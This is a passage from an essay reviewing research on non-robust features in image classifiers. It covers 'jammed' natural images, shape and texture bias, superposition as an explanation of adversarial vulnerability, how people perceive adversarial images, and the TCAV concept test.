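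### Images that only the standard network gets wrong

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that invisible patterns actively mislead normally trained networks on unaltered photographs. They compared a standard and a robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers. The robust version had trained against perturbations of size up to 1, by the measure used for CIFAR-10 above. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that changes each value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The two networks' answers divide ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into four groups:

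| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.1%), "common" | 5,002 (10.0%), "spurious" |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%), "jammed" | 9,787 (19.6%), "uninformative" |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that, on the jammed images, the standard network picks up a fragile pattern that points to the wrong class, and that the robust network succeeds because it is less sensitive to such patterns. They found similar proportions with 17 robust networks of five designs, with the share of jammed images ranging from 3.1 to 5.3 per cent.

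They first tested this explanation with a low-pass filter, which removes waves above a chosen number of cycles across the image. With a limit of 50 cycles, roughly the detail a 100-by-100-pixel picture can hold, the standard network got 31.8 per cent of the jammed images right, and its accuracy on the common images fell from 100 to 85.1 per cent. With a limit of 30 cycles, accuracy on the spurious images fell from 100 to 23.7 per cent. Zooming in on the centre of each image also raised accuracy on the jammed images and lowered it on the spurious ones.

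In their second test, frequency grafting, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the misleading detail works by itself. They combined the fast waves of a jammed image with the slow waves of a common one. If the detail worked by itself, the hybrid should often have received the jammed image's wrong label, but this happened for only 0.17 per cent of random pairs. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the structure of the image it came from. If so, a word for the detail alone would be no use, because the same detail would have no effect in another photograph.

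In the third test, the researchers cropped 2 per cent from the edges of every image, enlarged the rest to the original size and sorted the images again. About a third of the jammed images, 738 of 2,140, left the group, but 873 others joined it. Crops of up to 8 per cent replaced more of the group but still left it with just under 2,300 images. The paper calls this the "Substitution Paradox", because each failure is easy to fix but the number of failures hardly changes. A moving car's view of a pedestrian can easily change by 2 per cent from one moment to the next, so failures that behaved this way would be hard to exclude with any list of conditions.

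### How much do two standard networks disagree?

Any two imperfect networks will disagree on some images, so the 4.3 per cent means little without a baseline. The main results of *Natural Jammers* always compare a standard network with a robust one. They lack the obvious control, which is to train a second standard network and count the images that it gets right and the first gets wrong.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained two standard ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. On 8.5 per cent of ImageNet images, exactly one of the two was right. Since they were about equally accurate, each was the only one right on roughly half of those, or 4.25 per cent of all images. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues found that retraining a network of a closely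 related design changed its answer on 5.87 per cent of the images it had first classified correctly. With an accuracy of 76 per cent, that is about 4.5 per cent of all images.

Retraining a standard network therefore corrects about as many of its errors as switching to a robust one. The comparison is not exact, because the training recipes differ and the robust ResNet-50 is about six percentage points less accurate, so it would normally correct fewer errors. But a less accurate standard network can correct just as many. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also compared their ResNet-50 with VGG19, an older design that was about two points less accurate. Exactly one of the two was right on 12.3 per cent of images, which implies that VGG19 alone was right on about 5 per cent. So the size of the jammed group is not evidence that fragile patterns are misleading the standard network.

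The same problem affects the filter test. By definition, the standard network gets every jammed image wrong and every common and spurious image right, so changing the images can only raise its accuracy on the first group and lower it on the other two. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a basset hound a score of 0.41 for "beagle" and 0.39 for "basset hound". Almost any disturbance might reverse the order, whether or not a misleading pattern caused the error. The standard network's average confidence was 52 per cent on the jammed images and 66 per cent on the spurious images, which fits the idea that many of its errors on the jammed images were close calls.

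A better test would apply the filter to images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right. If far fewer than 31.8 per cent of them recovered, the jammed images would be special in some way. It would also help to know how many of the 9,787 images that both networks get wrong recover under the filter, since the paper's main results cover only the other three groups. The filter is a poor way to improve the network, because it corrects the network's answers on about 680 jammed images but makes them wrong on about 4,900 common ones.

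The grafting test also needs a comparison with how often the fine detail of a correctly classified image carries its label to a new picture. The grafted pictures matched the jammed image's label 0.17 per cent of the time, close to the 0.1 per cent we would get by picking one of 1,000 labels at random. But the network recognises 85.1 per cent of common images from the slow waves alone, and fine detail from any photograph might rarely overcome them. The result does count against a strong version of the jammer idea, in which the detail is a self-contained pattern that misleads the network wherever it occurs.

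The Substitution Paradox also has a simpler explanation. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that a range of ResNet-18 variants all got the same 48.2 per cent of ImageNet images right and the same 14.3 per cent wrong, so they differed only on the remaining 37.5 per cent. Many of these contested images are presumably close calls, so a small crop will push some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The size of the jammed group is half the difference between the share of images that exactly one network gets right and the gap in accuracy between the networks. A 2 per cent crop has little effect on either quantity, so the group stays about the same size even though its members change.

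Which images are jammed also depends heavily on the network. Zhang and colleagues divided the number of images that two jammed groups share by the number in either group. The result was between 0.40 and 0.47 when they compared one standard network with two robust networks of the same design. Between designs it was typically below 0.15, while two unrelated groups of this size would score about 0.02. This could mean that each network learns its own misleading patterns, or that borderline images turn out differently in each training run. Either way, a list of one network's jammed images would be of little use for predicting where another will fail.

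The spurious group, which the standard network gets right and the robust one gets wrong, provides better evidence. It makes up 10.0 per cent of all images, more than twice what we would expect from retraining. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove something that helps on ordinary photographs, as Tsipras and colleagues predicted. Nearly a quarter of the standard network's correct answers on these images are still correct after filtering, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that these answers rely entirely on high-frequency shortcuts. The filter's limit of 30 cycles also removes detail that people can see and use, such as the markings that distinguish one bird from another.

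### Medical images

The medical study mentioned earlier, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measures both the benefit and the cost of fragile patterns. It covers five classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound and microscope slides. For each task, the researchers trained three networks of the same design:

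- a standard network on the original images
- a robust network, with an added penalty whenever a perturbation of up to 4/255 per pixel value changes its output
- a "nonrobust-only" network, on perturbed images relabelled with random target classes

They searched extensively for good training settings for each network and used the same modern training techniques throughout, so the differences are unlikely to come from training one kind of network carelessly.

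On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides in nine classes, the nonrobust-only network reached a balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) of 59.24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it reached 81.62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers attribute these results to non-robust features alone, but they used only random target labels. With such labels, visible features can account for part of the accuracy, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

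The comparison between the standard and robust networks doesn't depend on relabelling. The researchers tested both on the original images and on copies with artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, changed contrast and JPEG compression:

| Task and test images | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, original | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
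| OctMNIST (retinal scans), original | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The standard network did better on the original images in all five tasks, by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, the robust network did better in every task except PneumoniaMNIST. The standard network scored 27.72 per cent on corrupted OctMNIST images, hardly better than guessing among the four classes. The corruptions were not designed to cause errors, and a hospital could introduce blur or compression just by changing its equipment. These results are the strongest evidence here that fragile patterns matter without an attacker. The patterns seem to help while the images resemble the training set, then fail when image quality changes. The nonrobust-only networks generally lost accuracy under corruption as the standard ones did, which fits this account.

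The size of the effect is less certain. Adversarial training changes more than which fragile patterns a network uses, so the missing patterns may not account for the whole 12-point loss on PathMNIST. The standard networks had never trained on corrupted images, and the researchers acknowledge that such training might narrow the gap. They used only one type of network and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and they did not test on images from a different hospital.

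Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every change in conditions. Yin and colleagues found that it helped against corruptions that mainly affect fine detail but reduced accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Fog lowers contrast over large areas, so it mostly alters the slow waves. An engineer who chose a robust detector for a car to avoid invisible patterns might therefore make detection worse in fog, a condition that people can see and name and that the car's operating domain has to mention.

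### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Perturbations, filters and corruptions change a network's output while people still recognise the image. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for images that look completely different to people but produce almost the same activity in the network. They started with noise and adjusted its pixels until the activity in a chosen layer matched that for a natural photograph. The result is called a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people.

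The network assigned these metamers to the same class as the original photographs. When Feather and colleagues asked people to choose among 16 categories, they could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but not most of those made from the late layers of standard networks. Adversarial training made the late-layer metamers easier to recognise, though not as easy as natural images. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

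Metamers are artificial images that a camera would be very unlikely to produce. We can learn little from them about how often a detector fails on a real street, but they do limit what we can infer from its successes. If a network responds the same way to a dog and to something that looks like coloured static, the parts we would use to describe the dog, such as its ears and legs, are not necessary for that response. The description "detects dogs" could therefore fit the network's behaviour on every photograph we have tried and still be wrong about what an image must contain to produce the response.

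### Texture, an unexpected cue with a name

Some surprising behaviour in vision networks can be described in ordinary words. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested convolutional networks, or CNNs, which build up their answers from small patches of the image. They used an algorithm to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then measured shape bias, the percentage of answers that matched the shape out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored about 96 per cent and a standard ResNet-50 only 22 per cent. Few people would have guessed that the network would call the cat an elephant, but the explanation is easy to understand because it relies on texture, a familiar concept that nobody had thought to check.

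Models that combine vision with language score between the two. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the same images to models that can answer questions about pictures, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0. When the models had to choose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. CLIP, which supplies the image encoder for many of them, scored about 60 per cent. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures may not hold for their successors. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on its accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift from texture towards shape when language guides the training of a vision network on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

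Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. More fundamentally, a network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet not need it on ordinary images, where the two agree.

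Burgert and colleagues therefore took photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a coarse grid to disrupt overall shape and a finer one to disrupt local shape, and they used a smoothing filter to reduce texture. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
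|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

On this test, the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a beak, and CLIP's results are closest to people's. But the smoothing filter removes only about half of the texture by the researchers' own measures, so the ResNet-50 may rely on texture more than the 80 per cent suggests. Networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs rely much more on texture, and those trained on medical images rely more on colour.

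In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that people often disagreed about which textures the original images contained. The shape bias score can be misleading too, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The researchers built a new test from separate shape and texture images that people can recognise reliably, and measured how high the network ranks the correct class among all 1,000. ResNet-50's preference for texture, where 0.5 is neutral, fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one. On the new test, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, favoured shape, and so did DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. A network can therefore come to favour shape without being trained on language.

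Texture is about as easy a cue to describe as we could hope for, since it has a familiar name and researchers can manipulate it in a photograph. Yet the same type of network looks strongly biased towards texture on one test and neutral on another, partly because each team defined texture by a different change to the pixels. The answer also depends on whether an elephant's wrinkles count as texture or as many small shapes. An engineer who wrote "relies on texture" in a safety document would also have to specify the test.

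## Are the patterns alien properties, artefacts of processing, or mixtures of ordinary features?

Unlike texture, the patterns in the relabelling experiments have no name, and whether they could have one depends on what they are. They might be real properties of cats and deer that humans can't see, in which case a new word could refer to them, much as "ultraviolet" refers to light nobody can see. They might be artefacts of how a network processes an image, in which case a useful description would describe the processing. Or they might be many ordinary features, each raised very slightly, that affect one another because the network stores them in too little space. People could then name every feature and still not know what the mixture does.

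### Real properties that people miss

Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as properties of the data. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives an example of what such a property might be. Most people have three types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, but many animals have a fourth. A patch of plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may show strong contrasts to another bird, and those contrasts may explain why a mating display works.

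An ornithologist could measure the contrast with an instrument and give it a name, and researchers might name non-robust features in the same way.

### Grue and green

Naming the pattern would not show whether it will keep predicting the label. Buckner connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before the start of 2040, or blue after that. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colours for emeralds from 2040 on. Everybody would predict green, and Goodman asked what justifies that prediction.

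The date in the definition of "grue" (green before time t and blue after it) doesn't show that the word is more contrived than "green", because which word needs a date depends on which words we start with. Define "bleen" as blue before t and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before t and bleen after it, and would think ours was the word with a date in it. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying things.

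W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped our senses to notice some similarities and ignore others, because tracking the ones we notice helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust that the groupings that seem natural to us are natural kinds, meaning groups whose members really belong together. A vision network has no such evolutionary history, and its training favours whatever features predict the labels. But Buckner points out that Quine's argument doesn't show that unnatural features are poor guides. Quine himself expected mature sciences to replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever concepts worked best in their theories.

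Grue is also easy to put into words. Nakkiran's constructed features, which reverse only on images that never occur, are similar. So an engineer might define a feature perfectly in words and still not know whether it will detect pedestrians in another city.

Buckner does move too quickly when he writes that "non-robust" means incomprehensible to humans, since the formal definition mentions only perturbations.

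### Lens flares and migraines

Buckner's main argument is that researchers have overlooked artefacts, a possibility between random noise and real signal. An artefact comes from an interaction between the world and the instrument that records it. We can use a lens flare to work out where a light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape and colour depend on the lens as much as on the light. Similarly, a listener who has never heard of the Doppler effect will conclude that the horn itself changes pitch as a train passes, but once they understand the effect, they can use the change they hear to work out the train's speed.

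His oddest example comes from his own experience. On one of his cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of a particular forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other visual migraines while he lived there, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

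Neural networks can produce artefacts. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns on their pictures. Researchers traced these to the step size of one operation and how it interacted with the data, and found ways to reduce them. Buckner thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the late layers of a classifier contain comparable patterns that help with prediction, but he does not identify one.

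If he is right, the best name for such a pattern would refer to its cause, as "lens flare" does. If an engineer knew that a detector's "pedestrian" signal came partly from how one layer samples fine stripes, they could predict which fabrics would trigger it without seeing the pattern.

Buckner therefore proposes a taxonomy that would sort non-robust features into types and record which design choices produce each type. He starts with Goh's two constructions. The first is a sum of many weak patterns, which might be worth keeping, like a texture we can't recognise. (Buckner calls this sum robust, but Goh built it as an example of a useful non-robust feature.) The second is a mixture of a visible feature and a useless fragile one, which can be discarded because the visible feature predicts just as well alone.

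Buckner borrows triangulation from sociology to tell artefacts from real properties. Researchers study the same question with several imperfect methods and trust an answer that several of them produce. By this standard, the evidence on non-robust features is mixed. Five network designs learned from the same perturbed images, but Li and colleagues found that patterns from labelled training were of little use to networks that had learned in other ways. Buckner also suggests intervening, because acting on a real property should change other things too, whereas medicine that stops the aura changes nothing about the forest.

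### Many features in too few dimensions

Superposition offers a different explanation, in which the patterns may be mixtures of ordinary features. Suppose each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer of 512 numbers has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, and the network could read each one without interference from the others. But the network may need more than 512 features, in which case some directions have to overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers.

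Write the layer's activity as h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each a is how strongly the feature is present. The network reads feature j by measuring how far h extends along vⱼ, which gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The sum is the interference. It usually stays small, because only a few of the features are present in any one photograph.

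Suppose the target feature is "wheel", and 50 other features, such as "fur", "brick" and "glare on water", each overlap with it by 0.1. The network has learned to ignore any wheel reading below 0.2. A photograph of a brick wall has "brick" at full strength, 1, which adds only 0.1 to the wheel reading, so the network ignores it. An attacker then raises all 50 features by 0.05, too little for anyone to notice. The wheel reading rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the network registers a wheel. Raising "wheel" itself by 0.05 would have added only 0.05.

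All 51 names in this example are accurate on ordinary photographs, but the shortest description of the perturbation is a list of fifty small changes, and that list explains nothing without the fifty overlaps. Those overlaps are specific to one network, and the same changes might cancel out in another. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that determine the output, and fragile in one that doesn't. On this view, fragility depends on the network as well as the image pattern, whereas Ilyas and colleagues supposed that it was a property of the pattern alone.

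### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find the overlapping directions in a real network, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activity of one layer. It has a large set of learned directions, perhaps eight times as many as the layer has dimensions. For each activity h it calculates a strength for every direction, sets most of the strengths to zero and adds up what is left:

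h ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Here the d's are the learned directions, the s's are their strengths and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between h and its rebuilt version. To keep most strengths at zero, the designer either penalises their total or keeps only the k largest. People can look at the images that activate a direction most strongly and try to name it. These names don't cover any part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

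### Evidence from small models and ResNet-18

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire, starts with a model small enough to measure superposition exactly. The model is trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and restore all 100. It fits more features into those numbers when they are rarely present. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models, varying how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. They then attacked each model by changing its inputs by up to 10 per cent of the average input size, choosing the changes to make the restoration as bad as possible.

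Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although vulnerability dipped where features had formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and standard models had about twice the average interference of robust ones. The robust models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

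Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders, with 8, 16 or 32 directions active, to versions of ResNet-18 trained against perturbations of four sizes, from 0 to 5. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. They argue that more superposition should make activity harder to reconstruct, and say they have no other hypothesis for the difference. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail. Their activity would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

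Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, compared with 351 for images made by projected gradient descent and only 128 for those made by a one-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks activate many features at once. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activity may use many directions to rebuild any unusual activity.

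The more serious limitation is that Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18 to see whether its vulnerability changed too. They showed that robustness affects their proxy, but acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Interference between classes

Stevinson and colleagues (first published October 2025) avoid the proxy by studying a network's last step, where the directions are known. The score for class c is w_c · h, so w_c is the direction for that class. Their small model adds up evidence for each class but has to pass it through fewer numbers than there are classes. The best attack for turning class j into class k changes each input in proportion to v · (w_k − w_j), where v is that input's direction.

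Perturbations from projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. The algebra almost guarantees this match, because in a model this simple the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack follows a gradient. Two other results are more informative. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Perturbations computed for one model worked on another only 5 per cent of the time when the inputs were unrelated, but 98 per cent of the time when correlations in the data had forced both models to arrange their features in the same way.

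The researchers then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the last step. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the narrow layer represented CIFAR-10's ten classes with two numbers, but 0.16 when it used ten. The two-number network classified 58.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for the wider one, so the explanation works best in a network too inaccurate for practical use. It can also work without a narrow layer if training includes a strong penalty on large weights, which makes a network use fewer of its dimensions. This penalty raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

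Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They also find that separately trained networks develop similar overlaps, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together, so the overlaps may reflect regularities in the data. If so, a perturbation could be a mixture of ordinary features and still carry information about real deer, which would make superposition compatible with the relabelling results. Gorton and Lewis suggest something similar, but none of their experiments tests it.

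### What people can see in adversarial images

The comparison with birds' colour vision assumes that people can't perceive the patterns. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, challenged the wider belief that adversarial images make no sense to people. They ran eight experiments with about 200 people each (400 in the last). They showed people images that had fooled a network and, in most cases, asked them to guess the network's label. They reported that large majorities did better than chance, including 88 per cent of participants when all 48 possible labels were on the screen.

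Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. A participant who matched the network on two images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this measure, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. They recalculated the average share of images on which people matched it:

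| Images | Options | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
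| Objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

In the remaining experiment, people simply said what each abstract pattern looked like, and agreement was 10.0 per cent.

Most of these patterns are easy to see, unlike the perturbations in the relabelling experiments. In a well-known example, a faint perturbation makes a network call a photograph of a panda a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in it, but added that this might be because human eyes and screens have limited sharpness, and have little to do with how people recognise objects.

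Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs with computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. They then showed the images to 38 people for only 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked, for example, "cat or dog?" The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, enough to notice on the screen but not enough to change what a person with plenty of time would call the picture.

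The control images had the same perturbation added upside down, so it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. When neither of the available answers was right, as with an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", people chose the target class more often than chance would predict.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points in what appear to be the same 38 people. With no time limit, the error rate on cats and dogs was still 13.5 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the control, so perturbations this large may work partly by covering useful parts of the picture.

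Veerabadran and colleagues therefore also tested much fainter perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, with no time limit. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. In one, they saw two copies of the same photograph, say an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the copy that looked more like a cat. Across the three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2 levels, roughly the size of the CIFAR-10 perturbations in the relabelling experiments, people in the omelette experiment chose the same copy as the networks in 52 per cent of trials, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network not used to compute the perturbations.

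People therefore respond to these patterns, but only slightly. If every judgement were independent and had a 52 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote would need about 1,700 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to.

### Is a good guess a description?

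If people could describe what the network responds to, their agreement with its labels should not fall much when the wrong options are harder to rule out. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the abstract patterns, including a fluorescent orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano with more than 99 per cent confidence. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 25 per cent. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the picture (for the orange curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"), agreement fell to 28.5 per cent. Agreement was at chance for static-like images the researchers generated themselves.

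The participants could probably have described the picture as an orange curve, but that description also fits lighters and table lamps, and it leaves out whatever makes the network choose "volcano" from 1,000 labels. Above-chance guessing shows that people perceive something related to the network's output, but a description would also have to let them recognise the pattern in new images, and tell when it is absent, without a short list of answers to choose from. With the fainter perturbations, people may not even be able to say what influenced their choice.

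Researchers have begun to describe the perturbations themselves. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that theirs tended to break up or strengthen edges and to alter texture. Veerabadran and colleagues measured the edges and found that people were slightly more likely to choose the image whose perturbation contained stronger ones, with a correlation of 0.16. The description "adds faint edges" is in plain English, but it is too general to identify which faint edges make an omelette look like a cat.

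### Are robust features human features?

Ilyas and colleagues hoped that different training would make networks depend on features people recognise. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* gives some support to that hope.

 This 2023 study found that small perturbations computed from standard networks left people's categories stable, while equally limited ones computed from robust networks often changed what people saw, and could push it towards a chosen category. (The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured would hardly show up in a test of whether people change their answer.)

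Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images that robust networks and people classify differently. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust networks confidently assigned different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, depending on the network, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85 per cent of the time.

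The networks' average had to be close to 50 per cent, because on every picture exactly one of the two networks could match the person. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Robust networks therefore still use criteria that people don't share, at least on pictures chosen to expose those criteria. This also means that adversarial training alone won't produce a network that ordinary words can describe.

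### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when researchers change the measurement, the network or the space available for features:

| Test | Real property | Processing artefact | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the pattern in new photographs without using a network | It still predicts the label | It is missing or loses its meaning | Each ingredient is there, but their joint effect is not |
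| Change the network's design and keep the images | The pattern stays useful | It changes in ways the design explains | It changes if the overlaps change |
| Give the same features more dimensions | The pattern stays fragile | No particular change | The attack stops working |

So far, only the small models have passed the last test for interference. Non-robust features transfer between network designs, which is evidence that they are real properties, but they would also transfer if the designs shared an artefact or had similar overlaps between features. Researchers traced the checkerboards to a particular processing step, but nobody has yet done this for a non-robust feature in a classifier.

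More than one explanation could be true of the same pattern, since a real regularity in the images might become fragile only because of how a network stores it. The first test needs photographs from a different camera, because one camera's compression might leave faint marks around people in dark clothing. Those marks would predict "pedestrian" in every new photograph that camera took, but would disappear when the manufacturer changed camera suppliers.

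## How much of a network's output can a list of named concepts account for?

The unnamed patterns may matter little in practice if concepts that people can name account for nearly all of a network's output. Some researchers test this by looking for named concepts inside existing networks. Others build networks that make predictions only from a list of such concepts, and measure how much this reduces accuracy.

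### Fitting a direction to a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the best-known test for a single concept in an existing network. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and random pictures, then fits a linear probe that separates the two groups by their activity h(x) in a chosen layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the striped side.

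The analyst next takes photographs of zebras and calculates what a tiny step along v would do to the zebra score. If g turns the layer's activity into that score, the answer for image x is the slope

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where ∇g lists how fast the score rises with each number in the layer. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score in nine photographs out of ten.

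Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In two widely used networks, the test confirmed that red matters for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which networks were trained on pictures with a caption at the bottom, such as a taxi with the word "cab", so that some networks relied on the caption and others on the object. Fifty people then tried to tell from explanations which one a network relied on. Only 52 per cent got it right from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, but people were almost always right when they saw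 TCAV scores.

Like any probe, the direction may pick up something other than what the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues made a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs were wearing suits.

### Why a high score doesn't mean a full explanation

TCAV counts only whether each slope is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score by 0.001 in every photograph, and a step towards "shaped like a horse" raises it by 2, both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1. In the last layer before the output, the zebra score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a concept's slope is the same for every image and its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

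TCAV can also make an essential concept look irrelevant. Suppose a network responds when exactly one of two concepts, a and b, is present, and its output is a + b − 2ab. The slope with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is positive when b is absent and negative when b is present. If half of the images that trigger a response contain only a and the other half only b, the TCAV score for a is 0.5, which the test treats as no relationship.

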